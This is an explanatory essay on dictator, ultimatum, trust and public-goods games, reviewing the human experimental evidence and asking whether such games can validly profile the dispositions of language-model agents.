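# Can behaviour in social-preference games profile an AI agent's dispositions?

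## The four games and the idea of a behavioural profile

Social-preference games are short experimental tasks in which players' choices determine how much money they keep and how much someone else gets. Experimental economists use them to measure social preferences, which are concerns for other people's payoffs, or for how payoffs are distributed, that affect a person's choices. Much of the research uses four of these games: the dictator, ultimatum, trust and public-goods games. More recently, researchers have given the same games to language models and used the results to describe one model as fair, another as trusting and a third as cooperative. The set of scores behind such a description is a behavioural profile. Inferring character from how a player divides a few small sums takes several steps, starting with the rules of each game.

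### The rules, and how people play

Each game has a theoretical benchmark, which is the choice of a player who cares only about their own money. Standard economic theory long assumed that everyone is such a player. Lim and Yu (2015), in *Aging and wisdom*, a review of how decisions change with age, call the experimental evidence against that assumption overwhelming. The worked examples follow Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2015), in *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, who ran all four games with £10.

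In the dictator game, one player divides the £10 with another, who has no say. A purely self-interested dictator hands over nothing. Engel's 2011 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies) covered 129 experiments. By Lim and Yu's account, 36% of the dictators gave nothing, while the other 64% gave 43% of the sum on average. The average across all dictators was therefore about 27%. A language model that gave 27% every time would match this average but not the split between dictators who gave nothing and those who gave something. Almost 95% of these dictators were students, so they are a narrow sample of humans.

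The ultimatum game adds a veto. A proposer offers a split, and if the responder rejects it, both get nothing. If the proposer has £10 and offers £4, acceptance leaves the proposer with £6, and rejection leaves both with zero. A self-interested responder would accept any positive amount, and a self-interested proposer who foresaw this would offer a penny. People behave differently in experiments. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) pooled 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40.4% on average and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Results varied widely between studies, and the paper cites average offers of 26% in one experiment in Peru and 51% in one in Japan, each with a couple of dozen participants or fewer. Researchers often report the minimum acceptable offer, which is the smallest offer a responder will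 accept, instead of the rejection rate.

In the trust game, a sender starts with £10 and passes any part of it to a receiver. The experimenter triples the amount passed, and the receiver decides how much to return. If the sender passes £6, the receiver gets £18. If the receiver then returns £8, the sender finishes with £12 and the receiver with £10, so both have gained. But a self-interested receiver would return nothing, and a self-interested sender who expected this would send nothing. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. On average, senders passed on half of what they had, and receivers returned 37% of the amount available to them. When the receiver holds only the tripled money, returning one third exactly repays the sender, so senders in these experiments roughly broke even on average. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues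 (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, obtained similar figures from 7,236 adults in representative samples from six countries. Senders passed on 60% and receivers returned 34%. In their version, the receiver also had an endowment to return money from. Studies differ on this, which changes what the percentage returned means.

The public-goods game extends the problem to a group. Four players hold £10 each and decide at the same moment how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and shares equally among all four. Each pound contributed pays 50p to every player, including the contributor, so it leaves the contributor 50p worse off and the group £1 better off. If everyone contributes everything, each ends with £20. If three do so and the fourth contributes nothing, the three end with £15 each and the fourth with £25. Whatever the others do, a player ends with the most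 money by contributing nothing. Lim and Yu report that the average contribution was 37.7% of the endowment in *Linear Public Goods Experiments* (Zelmer, 2003), a meta-analysis of 27 studies and 711 groups. Zelmer also found that contributions rise when a contributed pound pays more back to the contributor, when players can talk to one another and when the instructions have a positive framing. They fall when players have experience of the game or when the experimenter first asks them what they expect the others to do.

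Many studies of AI systems use a fifth game, the prisoner's dilemma, which is close to a public-goods game for two. Each player chooses to cooperate or defect. In Lim and Yu's version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 1. A player gets one more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. People cooperate often, though how often depends heavily on the payoffs. Mengel (2018), in *Risk and Temptation*, compared 96 studies and separated the risk of cooperating alone from the temptation to defect against a cooperator. Risk best explained the variation in cooperation in one-shot games, and temptation best explained it in games with a known number of rounds. A cooperation rate on its own, for a person or a model, therefore reflects much about the payoffs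 as well as the player.

### Playing once, playing repeatedly, and answering for every case

Experimenters run these games either repeatedly or one-shot, meaning a single round with a partner the player will not meet again. In a one-shot game, a player has no reputation to protect and no future favour to earn, which removes two selfish reasons for being generous. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez used only one-shot games for this reason, and also to keep what people learned or earned in one game from affecting the next.

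Behaviour in repeated games reflects more than a player's initial inclination. A self-interested player may cooperate in round one to secure a partner's cooperation in round two. Players also learn about their partners. *Trust learning in the repeated Trust Game*, a meta-analysis of 68 studies with over 8,000 participants, identifies the partner's rate of returning money as by far the strongest influence on how trust develops. In public-goods games, contributions commonly start at around half the endowment and decline over the rounds. An average over ten rounds combines the initial inclination with strategy and reactions to the other group members. This makes it a poor estimate of the inclination alone, though a researcher may want to study the combination.

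Some choices depend on what another player has already done, and a single round shows a player's response to only one case. In the strategy method, the player states a decision for every possible case, and the experimenter carries out the one that applies. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset for building digital imitations of some 2,000 people from their survey answers, contains a trust game of this kind. Receivers state how much they would return out of $3, $6, $9, $12 and $15, and their score is the average percentage. A receiver who always returns a third scores 33%, but so does one who rewards large transfers and punishes small ones by returning $0, $1, $3, $6 and $10. Telling them apart requires the five separate answers.

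In their public-goods game, Kovacs and colleagues asked participants to state a contribution for each average contribution by the others, from 0 to 10 units, and fitted a line through the eleven answers. The slope measures conditional cooperation, which is contributing more when others contribute more or are expected to. A player who matches the others unit for unit has a slope of 1 and one who always gives 5 has a slope of 0, although the two might well contribute the same amount in an ordinary round.

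In the ultimatum game, the responder can either answer for each possible offer or name a single minimum acceptable offer. Naming a minimum is quicker, but it cannot record that a responder would reject an offer for being too high. Lim and Yu mention an experiment in which older participants were more likely to reject very high offers, apparently because they did not want an unfair advantage.

Researchers disagree about whether people respond to an imagined case as they would to a real one. Brandts and Charness (2011), in *The strategy versus the direct-response method*, surveyed 29 comparisons of the two methods, 16 of which found no difference. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that offers were higher and responders were less willing to accept them in ultimatum studies that used the strategy method. Chen and Schonger (2023), in *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II*, report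 differences large enough that small changes in what the task made salient could reverse the direction of a treatment effect. An experimenter can easily make the comparison with a language model by presenting each case in a fresh conversation, then asking for answers to all the cases together, and checking whether the answers agree.

### What a score would have to be

A disposition, or trait, is a lasting tendency to act in a certain way across a range of situations. If someone once gave a stranger half of £10, calling that person generous predicts that they will also act generously on other days and when other things are at stake. To support such predictions, researchers rely on a few statistical ideas, most of them borrowed from personality and ability testing.

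Correlation measures how closely two scores rise and fall together across a set of agents, on a scale from −1 to 1. At 1, the two scores lie on a rising straight line. At 0, there is no straight-line relation between them. At −1, they lie on a falling straight line, so high scores on the first go with low scores on the second. The square of a correlation gives the share of the variation in one score that the other accounts for. Kovacs and colleagues found that giving in the dictator game accounted for 13% of the variation in how much people sent in the trust game, more than anything else they measured. A correlation of about 0.36, taken by itself, would account for the same share. The connection is real but leaves most of the differences between senders unexplained.

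Factor analysis looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would account for a table of correlations. Suppose that dictator giving, trust-game returns and public-goods contributions all correlate with one another, while the minimum acceptable offer correlates with none of them. One factor would then account for the first three scores but not the fourth. The calculation doesn't name that factor, so a researcher who labels it "prosociality" is interpreting it, and a shared misunderstanding of the instructions could produce the same table.

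Reliability is the share of the differences between agents' scores that would reappear if the measurement were repeated. With a reliability of 0.5, half of the variation between agents is noise specific to the occasion. Because reliability depends on differences between agents, a score can be unreliable even when every agent behaves consistently. If ten models each give exactly £5 in every dictator game, the game cannot distinguish them, and there are no differences for a second round to reproduce.

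A score is valid if it measures what it is said to measure. A score can be reliable without being valid, as a bathroom scale's readings would be if they were used to measure height. A game's name doesn't guarantee that the game measures what the name suggests. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), which gives the trust game to language models, treats the amount sent as a measure of trust and cites the game's wide acceptance in behavioural economics as a sign of its validity. Wide acceptance is weak evidence of validity. A sender may expect a good return or may simply like giving money away, and Kovacs and colleagues call "trust" only a first approximation of what the transfer shows. A score has external validity if it predicts behaviour outside the test. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez worry that without external validity, work on social preferences could end up as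 research on how people play certain games in laboratories.

### What kind of player a language-model agent is

All of these ideas assume that the score belongs to an agent. With a human participant, it is obvious who the agent is. A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software then picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until the answer is complete. The same question can therefore produce £5 on one run and £3 on the next, and the operator can usually adjust how much the answers vary.

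A language-model agent consists of a model and the instructions, tools and software through which it acts. The system prompt contains the standing instructions the model receives before the task, such as to negotiate for a particular company. Tools are functions the model can call, for example to search the web or make a payment. The harness is the software that gives the model its task, tools and history and carries out its actions. These parts can change which game the model plays. If a harness leaves the earlier rounds of a repeated trust game out of the model's input, the model in effect plays a series of one-shot games, even if the experimenter meant to test repeated play.

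Two agents that share a model may behave quite differently, so a trust score might describe the model under almost any instructions, or only with one system prompt in one harness. Repeated runs also differ from a sample of people. If one model answers the same prompt a hundred times, the answers vary because of random sampling within a single agent, whereas the answers of a hundred people vary largely because the individuals differ. More runs give a better estimate of how that agent responds to that prompt, but they don't increase the number of agents in the sample.

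Two features of the human experiments also transfer poorly to language models. Oosterbeek and colleagues excluded studies without real money at stake because these record behaviour in a hypothetical situation. The same rule would exclude a study in which a language model divides an imaginary £10. Johnson and Mislin found that playing with a simulated counterpart significantly affects how much people send in the trust game. It is unclear which human condition is the right comparison when a model's counterpart is a line of text about "another player".

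### Two meanings of consistency

Researchers disagree about whether people or models behave consistently across games, and much of the disagreement arises because they use "consistency" to mean two different things. Rank-order consistency means that agents who give more than others in one game also give more than others in another. Researchers measure it with correlations across a group of agents. Parameter consistency means that one set of preferences, estimated from some of an agent's choices, predicts its choices in other games, so researchers can test it on a single agent.

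A simple model of preferences shows how far apart the two can be. Let an agent value each pound that goes to someone else at *w* times a pound of its own, so that it maximises

own money + *w* × other people's money.

With *w* = 0.5, the agent gives up £1 whenever others gain more than £2 as a result. In the dictator game they gain only £1, so it gives nothing. In the trust game the receiver gets £3 for each pound sent, so the agent sends all £10, even if it expects nothing back. In the public-goods game each pound contributed costs the agent 50p and brings the other three players £1.50 between them, the same three-to-one ratio, so it contributes everything. As a trust-game receiver it would return nothing, because each pound returned gives the sender only £1. The agent therefore looks selfish in two roles and very generous in the other two, although the same value of *w* predicts all four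 choices.

Behaviour can also be perfectly correlated across two games when the preferences estimated from one fail to predict behaviour in the other. Suppose three agents have estimated *w* values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, based on dictator games in which each pound given up delivers £2, £5 or £12. In the public-goods game, a contribution is worthwhile only if 1.5*w* exceeds 0.5, that is, if *w* is greater than one third, so the estimates imply that all three agents will contribute nothing. If they actually contribute £2, £4 and £6, the correlation between the estimates and the contributions is 1, but all three predictions are wrong.

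Describing real players takes a richer formula than this one, with terms for inequality aversion (a dislike of having either less or more than others) or reciprocity, and an allowance for error. That makes parameter consistency harder to test, because a prediction may fail either because the agent is inconsistent or because the formula is wrong. Testing rank-order consistency doesn't require a formula, but it does require many agents that differ from one another. A study of one model cannot measure it, however many runs the study contains, and a study of five models provides very little evidence. High rank-order consistency would justify saying that one model is more generous than another across these games. Predicting what a particular model will do in a game it has not yet played requires something closer to parameter consistency.

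### The chain of inference

Suppose a developer gives an agent a battery (a set of different games scored together) and concludes that the agent is fair and cooperative and would behave that way when negotiating a contract. That conclusion depends on five claims, any of which could be false even if the earlier ones are true.

1. The choice shows a motive. The agent offered £5 in the ultimatum game out of a concern for fairness, and not because it expected the responder to reject less or because an even split is the familiar answer to a familiar puzzle.

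2. The motive recurs in other games. The same concern for fairness helps to explain what the agent returns in the trust game and contributes in the public-goods game, in at least one of the two senses of consistency.

3. The scores are repeatable. Running the battery again would give much the same profile, so that the gap between this agent and another is larger than the variation that random sampling produces.

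4. The scores belong to the agent and not to the wording of the prompt. Calling the other player a "partner" or an "opponent", or reversing the order of the options, leaves the profile broadly intact. Repetition cannot establish this, since a thousand runs of one prompt share its wording.

5. The scores predict conduct elsewhere. An agent that splits £10 evenly with an anonymous player also deals fairly with a supplier when it has a client's instructions, access to a payment system and a reason to press for more.

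## What a single decision can reveal about motives

An even split in the ultimatum game can come from fairness or from fear of rejection, so a claim about motive needs more evidence than the choice itself. Experimenters usually get that evidence by changing one feature of a game that matters to only one of the possible motives, then comparing how people play the two versions. If proposers offer much less when the responder can't reject the offer, fear of rejection was probably part of the reason for the original offers. Such comparisons exist for all four games, but most explain the average behaviour of a group, and attributing a motive to one player takes further assumptions.

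### Why dictators give

There are at least three reasons to give in the dictator game, even though it seems the easiest of the four to interpret because the recipient cannot respond. An altruist values the recipient's gain. An inequality-averse dictator dislikes being so far ahead and would stop giving once the two were level. A third dictator may care about neither but still give a few pounds, because an experimenter has just given him money and asked whether he would like to share it, and keeping all of it would look bad.

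In *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games*, List (2007) tested how the available options affect giving. In his baseline game, both players received $5, and the dictator received another $5 and could pass on any part of it. Of 24 dictators, 71% gave something, and the average gift was $1.33. In a second group, dictators could also take $1 from the recipient, and only 35% gave anything. In a third group, dictators could take up to $5. Only 10% gave anything, and the average dictator took $2.48.

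These results are hard to explain if dictators care only about who ends up with what. Someone who gives $1 in the baseline game prefers final payoffs of $9 and $6 to payoffs of $10 and $5. Both outcomes remain available when taking $1 is allowed, and the new outcome, $11 and $4, favours the dictator even more than the one already rejected. The usual economic models of altruism and inequality aversion therefore imply that this dictator should still give $1. Yet the share of givers halved. List suggests that the extra option changed the norm, because giving nothing is the most selfish choice in the baseline game but shows some restraint when the dictator could have taken money. List describes this reading as speculative, and the baseline group was small.

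The dictators didn't become entirely selfish, either. In a fourth version, participants first earned their money by spending half an hour sorting mail for a charity fund-raiser. Only 6% of the dictators then gave anything, but 66% neither gave nor took, although they could have taken up to $5. Their restraint suggests considerable respect for what the other person had earned, even though this group was the least generous of the four if judged only by gifts.

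Bardsley (2008), in *Dictator game giving*, also found that allowing dictators to take money could reverse their generosity, but drew a harsher conclusion. He thinks the data favour the explanation that gifts in dictator games are an artefact of the experiment, produced by participants' sense of what the experimenter wants to see. The other explanation he considers is that people value an outcome differently depending on the other options available. Either explanation is a problem for profiling, because a dictator's £3 gift would then describe the dictator only in combination with a particular list of options.

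### Offers made under the threat of rejection

A selfish proposer in the ultimatum game has a good reason to make generous offers. If the pie is £20 and everyone accepts an even split, offering £10 earns the proposer a certain £10. Offering £6 earns £14 if the responder accepts and nothing otherwise, so it pays better on average only if the chance of acceptance is above 10/14, or about 71%. A proposer who puts the chance at 60% should prefer the even split to the £6 offer without caring about fairness, and a dislike of risk would strengthen that preference. Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010), in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences*, asked participants which offers they would accept out of £20. Enough of them demanded a high minimum that offering half was the best choice for a purely selfish proposer.

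A dictator game over the same sum removes this reason, because the recipient cannot reject the split. The meta-analytic averages are about 40% for ultimatum offers and 27% for dictator gifts, which would attribute roughly a third of the average ultimatum offer to the veto. List puts the usual dictator gift nearer 20%, which would raise the veto's share to half. Both estimates are approximate because they compare different people in different studies. A better design has the same people, or people drawn at random from the same pool, play both games with the same stakes and nearly the same instructions.

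The amount an agent gives in the dictator game, where the recipient can't veto the offer, isn't a pure measure of fairness, because dictators can also give for other reasons. If an agent offers no more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient does have a veto, as is the case for some language models, it may be following a fairness rule that makes the veto irrelevant, or it may have failed to take the veto into account.

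Responders' motives are just as mixed. A responder who rejects £6 out of £20 gives up £6 to deprive the proposer of £14. She may dislike ending up £8 behind, or she may want to punish the proposer for an unkind offer, which economists call negative reciprocity. Her minimum acceptable offer in the standard ultimatum game alone can't distinguish these motives. An experiment can separate them by having somebody other than the proposer determine the split, because the inequality stays the same while the proposer's unkindness disappears. *How to identify trust and reciprocity* (Cox, 2004) describes a 1995 experiment by Blount in which responders rejected fewer offers when a random draw had set them. When a third party with nothing to gain chose the offers, responders rejected either fewer than usual or about as many, depending on how Blount asked for their decisions. *Reciprocal Motives* addresses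 the same problem by pairing a cut-down ultimatum game with two dictator games as controls.

### Trust, generosity and risk

Sending money in the trust game can be an investment or a gift. Cox separated the two with three games, each played by different people.

The first game was an ordinary trust game in which both players began with $10. The second was identical except that the receiver couldn't return any money, so anything people sent must have had a motive other than investment. In the third, receivers and their partners began with the amounts that pairs in the first game had held after the sender's transfer, but the partners hadn't chosen to send anything. Receivers might still hand over money out of altruism or a dislike of being ahead, but they had no favour to repay.

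Senders passed on an average of $5.97 in the trust game and $3.63 when receivers could not return anything. Cox attributes the difference of $2.34, about 39% of the amount sent, to trust. Receivers returned $4.94 in the trust game and $2.06 when no sender had chosen to give them the money. The difference of $2.88, or 58% of the amount returned, is his estimate of positive reciprocity, the wish to repay a kindness. Ashraf et al. (2006), in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness*, interpret this experiment and an earlier one as attributing only relatively small fractions of the money to trust and reciprocity. That is a fair description of Cox's result for senders, but less so of his result for receivers.

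The estimate for receivers is less secure than the one for senders. With 32 receivers in each game, a comparison of averages favoured reciprocity, but a test comparing the whole distributions found no significant difference. In *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026) repeated the three games online with participants in the United States. Senders again passed on less when the receiver could return nothing. But receivers didn't give back significantly less when the money had arrived automatically than when somebody had chosen to send it. A large return in the trust game may therefore show little more than a willingness to share.

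The $2.34 is a difference between two groups, so it doesn't reveal an individual sender's motives. A person who sends $6 might be a complete altruist who would have sent $6 in either game. To find out, that person would have to play both games, and the first decision might influence the second.

Risk also complicates the comparison, because the trust game contains a gamble and the game with a passive receiver doesn't. Suppose a sender is considering passing on all £10. She thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the receiver will return £15 of the resulting £30, and a one-in-three chance of getting nothing back. Her average return is £10, exactly what she would give up. She will keep the money if she dislikes risk and send it if she enjoys risk, even if her opinion of the receiver is the same. Separating trust from a taste for gambling therefore requires another control, such as a lottery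 with the same odds and no receiver. Researchers can also test for generosity by varying how rich the receiver is, since a generous sender has a reason to send more to a poor receiver and a sender who only hopes for a return does not.

The last, more fundamental objection came from a referee of the paper, who questioned the assumption that preferences are characteristics of agents. The comparison between the three games depends on that assumption. Each game may instead bring a different norm of fairness to mind, and people may apply a different rule of thumb in each. If so, subtracting one average from another would not isolate a motive. Cox reports the objection and leaves it for later research. List and Bardsley found the same difficulty in the dictator game.

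### Contributions, expectations and mistakes

Someone who puts nothing into a common pot may want to live off the others' contributions, or may be willing to match what the others contribute but expect them to contribute nothing. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) introduced a way to tell these motives apart, and the schedule that Kovacs and colleagues used is derived from it.

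Each member of a four-person group received 20 tokens, and every token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to each member. Participants first chose a single contribution and then filled in the schedule, a table with an entry for each average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. To give people a reason to take both tasks seriously, the experimenters picked one member of each group at random and used that person's table, along with the single contributions of the other three. If those three contributed 4, 6 and 8 tokens, the experimenters used the fourth player's entry for the average, 6. Participants could therefore fill in the table without guessing what the others would contribute. A selfish player who understands the game should enter zero in every row.

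Of the 44 students, 13 were free riders. Another 22 were conditional cooperators, although only four matched the others exactly and most of the rest gave somewhat less. Six more raised their contributions until the others' average reached about 10 tokens and then reduced them. In the single decision, the conditional cooperators contributed 8.4 tokens on average and the free riders 2.0. But contributions varied so much within each type that this decision alone would have been a poor guide to a student's type.

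The tables also suggest why contributions fall over the rounds of a repeated game. If most people contribute a little less than the others did, and some contribute nothing, conditional cooperators have a reason to contribute less each round, even if nobody's preferences change. A falling contribution is therefore weak evidence that a player has become more selfish.

Even a complete table doesn't explain why someone matches other people's contributions. They may have misunderstood the game. *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference* (2022) reports an experiment in which 845 participants filled in the table twice, once for human partners and once for computers that contributed at random. The instructions made clear that only the participant would earn anything in the game with computers, so contributing there helped nobody. Yet 69% cooperated conditionally with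 computers, compared with 76% with humans, and average contributions with computers were 89% as large as with humans. Only 7% cooperated conditionally with humans and gave nothing with computers, as the usual interpretation requires.

Confusion would account for much of this, since many people wrongly think that the most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. The layout may add to the problem, because people are more likely to vary their answers when a table has a separate row for every case. People who have learned to cooperate may also carry the habit over to computers. That habit would be a kind of social disposition, but it would operate whether or not anyone benefits. The control with computers cannot separate habit from misunderstanding, but it does show that a rising schedule is not enough evidence that a player cares about the others.

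### A formula for inequality aversion

The comparisons so far change a game and look at what happens to average behaviour. Economists have also tried to describe the motives of an individual by a few numbers. Fehr and Schmidt proposed the best-known formula of this kind in 1999. For two players it is

U = own − α·max(other − own, 0) − β·max(own − other, 0),

where "own" and "other" are the two players' payoffs in money and U is the value of the outcome to the player making the choice. The player loses α for every pound by which the other is ahead, and β for every pound by which she is ahead herself. Blanco and colleagues call α the envy parameter and β the guilt parameter. A purely selfish player has zero for both.

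Responses in the ultimatum game can be used to estimate α. If a responder is exactly indifferent between accepting £6 out of £20 and rejecting it, the two outcomes are worth the same to her. Accepting leaves her with £6 and the proposer with £14, which is worth 6 − 8α to her. Rejecting leaves both with nothing, which is worth 0. The two are equal when α = 6/8 = 0.75. In practice, offers often come in whole pounds, so a responder who accepts £6 and rejects £5 could have an α anywhere between 0.5 and 0.75. The estimate becomes very rough near an even split. If a responder accepts £10 and rejects £9, we can conclude only that her α is at least 4.5.

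An ordinary dictator game is of little use for estimating β. While the dictator is ahead, each £1 he gives away narrows the gap by £2, so giving is worthwhile if 2β is greater than 1. The formula predicts that a dictator with β below 0.5 will keep everything and one with β above 0.5 will give half. It doesn't explain the many people who give something in between, unless their β is exactly 0.5.

Blanco and colleagues used a different task for this reason. Their dictators made 21 choices between keeping £20, with nothing for the recipient, and an equal split that ranged from £0 to £20 each. Suppose the responder from the previous example is indifferent between (20, 0) and (12, 12). The unequal outcome is worth 20 − 20β to her and the equal one is worth 12, so β = 1 − 12/20 = 0.4. She would sacrifice up to £8 for an equal split. In an ordinary dictator game, where an equal split costs her £10,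 she would give nothing.

Her two numbers, α = 0.75 and β = 0.4, yield predictions for games she hasn't played. One example is a two-player public-goods game in which each player has £10 and every pound contributed pays 70p to both. If she contributes less than her partner, she is ahead by the difference. Contributing another pound costs her 30p and narrows the gap by £1, so it is worthwhile if β is above 0.3, as hers is. Once she has matched her partner, any further pound costs 30p and also puts her behind, which she dislikes more than being ahead. The formula therefore predicts that she will match whatever she expects her partner to contribute. If she expects nothing, she will contribute nothing, and an observer who saw only that decision would take her for a free rider.

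In a prisoner's dilemma where one player moves first, the second player knows what her partner has done, so her choice doesn't depend on a belief about it. In the version that Blanco and colleagues used, both players get £14 if both cooperate and £10 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £17 and the cooperator £7. Suppose the first player has cooperated. Cooperating is then worth 14 to the second player, and defecting is worth 17 − 10β. With her β of 0.4, defecting is worth 13, so she cooperates. The threshold is again a β of 0.3. The payoffs are the same as in the public-goods game if each player contributes either everything or nothing.

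Her choice as first mover again depends on her beliefs. Cooperation is worth 14 to her if her partner reciprocates, but only 7 − 0.75 × 10 = −0.5 if the partner defects. If she is sure that defecting would lead to mutual defection, worth 10, she should cooperate only when she thinks the chance of reciprocation is above about 72%. The same preferences therefore lead her to reciprocate cooperation reliably as second mover but to be cautious about cooperating as first mover.

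Changing the payoffs can make her defect too. If defecting against a cooperator paid £20 instead of £17, and the cooperator still got £7, she would gain £6 by defecting and the resulting gap would be £13. The threshold would rise to 6/13, or about 0.46, which is above her β. In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2024), Baader, Gächter and colleagues looked for this kind of change in eight sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Most second movers cooperated conditionally in some of the games and free rode in others. Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" but results from underlying social preferences interacting with the incentives of a particular game. If they are right, a profile should report the estimated preferences and the payoffs used to estimate them, instead of labelling someone a conditional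 cooperator.

In the data of Blanco and colleagues, the formula predicted the behaviour of the group much better than that of individuals. Part of the reason may be that the estimates are based on choices that can have more than one motive. If our responder rejected offers below £6 because she found them insulting, her α of 0.75 measures resentment, and we can infer little from it about how she would react to an inequality that nobody intended.

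### Rival models and the choices that separate them

Charness and Rabin proposed an influential alternative in 2002. In their model, people may care about increasing the total payoff and about helping whoever has least, and they may withdraw their goodwill from someone who has behaved badly. Without that last element, the two-player version gives some weight to the other player's payoff and the rest to one's own, and the weights can depend on whether one is ahead or behind. The Fehr-Schmidt formula has the same structure, with a weight of β on the other's payoff when one is ahead and −α when one is behind. The two models may therefore make the same predictions about a player who is ahead, but they differ on whether someone who is behind would pay to help a person who already has more.

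An ordinary dictator game doesn't test whether people give when they start with no more than the receiver, since the dictator starts with all the money. In Cox's game with a passive receiver, both players had $10, so sending the first dollar left the sender with $9 and the receiver with $13. Inequality aversion gives a sender no reason to do this, yet 19 of the 30 senders sent something. Under a simple weighting of the two payoffs, the transfer is worthwhile only if the sender places a weight of more than a quarter on the receiver's money even while falling behind.

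Ultimatum rejections create the opposite problem. A player who always gives positive weight to the proposer's payoff would never destroy £14 at a cost of £6 to herself. Models of this kind need reciprocity to explain why people reject low offers, whereas the Fehr-Schmidt formula needs only a positive α. Three choices help to separate the motives:

| Choice | Dislike of inequality | Concern for total payoffs | Reciprocity |
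|---|---|---|---|
| Give up £1 so that someone already ahead gets £3 | No | Yes, if strong enough | Only in return for kindness |
| Reject £6 out of £20 when a random draw set the offer | As readily as when a proposer set it | No | Less readily than when a proposer set it |
| Hand £1 to a poorer partner | Yes, if strong enough, however the money arrived | No, since the total stays the same | More readily if the partner had chosen to send it |

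Another test is to make contributing wasteful in a public-goods game. If two players each get back only 40p from every pound contributed, the pair loses 20p per pound. Someone with a β of 0.7 should still match her partner's contribution, because the threshold is now 0.6 and being ahead bothers her more than the waste. Someone who cares about the total should contribute nothing. *The sophistication of conditional cooperators* (2022) tracks a group of strong conditional cooperators as the incentives vary, and finds that they match contributions only when doing so makes the group better off overall. The paper interprets this as evidence that they are following a social norm, and against both inequality aversion and confusion.

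That seems hard to reconcile with the people who matched contributions from computers. Perhaps the two results came from different people, some careful and some confused. Or many people may follow a learned rule about matching, and notice when matching is wasteful but still apply the rule when their partner is a machine. Choosing between these explanations would require an experiment that varied both the incentives and the kind of partner for the same participants.

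An experimenter can give a language model a motive and then check whether its choices reveal it, which is hardly possible with people. In *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026) gave models simple dictator games taken from Charness and Rabin. Models told to care only about equity chose the equal outcomes, those told to care about efficiency chose the largest total, and those told to be self-interested chose the most for themselves. The games can therefore distinguish these three aims when an agent has been given one of them. Without such instructions, some models chose the efficient outcomes and others tended to choose selfishly. The efficient choices may not reflect a preference for efficiency, because a model could also make them by reproducing results memorised from published research, a danger that Horton and colleagues raise about simulations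 of this kind.

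## Whether people behave consistently across games and over time

Knowing why someone gave £4 in a dictator game adds little to a profile unless the same motive affects what they do in other games and on other days. Economists and psychologists have tested this by giving several games to the same people. Some conclude that people have a general inclination to cooperate, and others that behaviour in one game is a poor guide to behaviour in the next. They disagree less than these conclusions suggest, because most of the evidence for a general inclination concerns rank-order consistency, while the best-known evidence against it comes from a test of parameter consistency.

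### The evidence for a general inclination

The proposed trait is most often called the "cooperative phenotype", a name that comes from *Humans display a 'cooperative phenotype' that is domain general and temporally stable* (Peysakhovich, Nowak and Rand, 2014). In the paper's first experiment, 576 online participants made eight decisions in one-shot games. Four concerned cooperation: how much to give as a dictator, how much to send and how much to return in the trust game, and how much to contribute to a public good. Three concerned punishment: the lowest offer they would accept in the ultimatum game, whether to pay to reduce the earnings of someone who had treated them selfishly, and whether to pay to do the same to someone who had treated a third person selfishly. The eighth was a bid in an auction where losing bidders also pay.

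The four cooperation decisions correlated with one another at 0.41 on average, and the punishment decisions at 0.23. So people who gave more in one game tended to give more in the others, but how much they gave was almost uncorrelated with whether they punished.

Suppose Anna gave more than Ben in the dictator game. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.41 means there is about a 63% chance that Anna also contributes more to the public good, compared with 50% if the two games were unrelated. A researcher could easily detect this tendency in a large group, but it would be rash to call Anna the more cooperative person based on one game.

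The data of Peysakhovich and colleagues give little reason to expect that a responder with a high minimum acceptable offer, such as £8 out of £20, will share generously when she is the dictator, even though insisting on that much seems to show high standards of fairness. Yamagishi and colleagues (2012), in *Rejection of unfair offers in the ultimatum game is no evidence of strong reciprocity*, also found that rejecting offers did not correlate with behaviour in other games, including the dictator game. The same group did find strong correlations among games of cooperation in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?* (2013). A single fairness score that averages dictator gifts with ultimatum rejections would therefore combine two largely unrelated tendencies, at least in people.

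Peysakhovich and colleagues also report that two factors account for 79% of the variance. This can't refer to all the variation in the eight decisions, because the correlations they report are too low. If the variation in each decision counts as one unit, there are eight units in total. The best single summary of four decisions that all correlate with each other at 0.41 captures 1 + 3 × 0.41 = 2.23 units. For three punishment decisions that correlate at 0.23, it captures 1 + 2 × 0.23 = 1.46. Together the two summaries capture 3.69 of the eight units, or 46%, and leaving out the auction would raise this only to 53%. The calculation is approximate because it uses average correlations, but the error is too small to explain the gap between these figures and 79%.

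The 79% is probably a share of only the variation that the decisions have in common. Factor analysis separates this common variation from the variation peculiar to each decision, which includes noise, and some statistical software reports how much of the common part the factors explain. If the 79% is such a figure, two factors explain most of what the decisions have in common, but about half of the differences between people's choices remain unexplained.

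Rostovtseva, Puurtinen and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling the many facets of human cooperation in an experimental study*, repeated the exercise in person, with ten decisions and stakes more than 20 times as high. They presented the games as everyday stories, so the trust game, for example, became a decision about whether to leave goods with an unknown market seller. Giving, trusting, returning money and cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma were again correlated with one another. A high minimum acceptable offer was again correlated with punishment, and willingness to take a risk on a partner's cooperation belonged to neither group. *Cooperation across multiple game theoretical paradigms is increased by fear* found the same division in a set of games that also included charitable donations and restraint in using a common resource.

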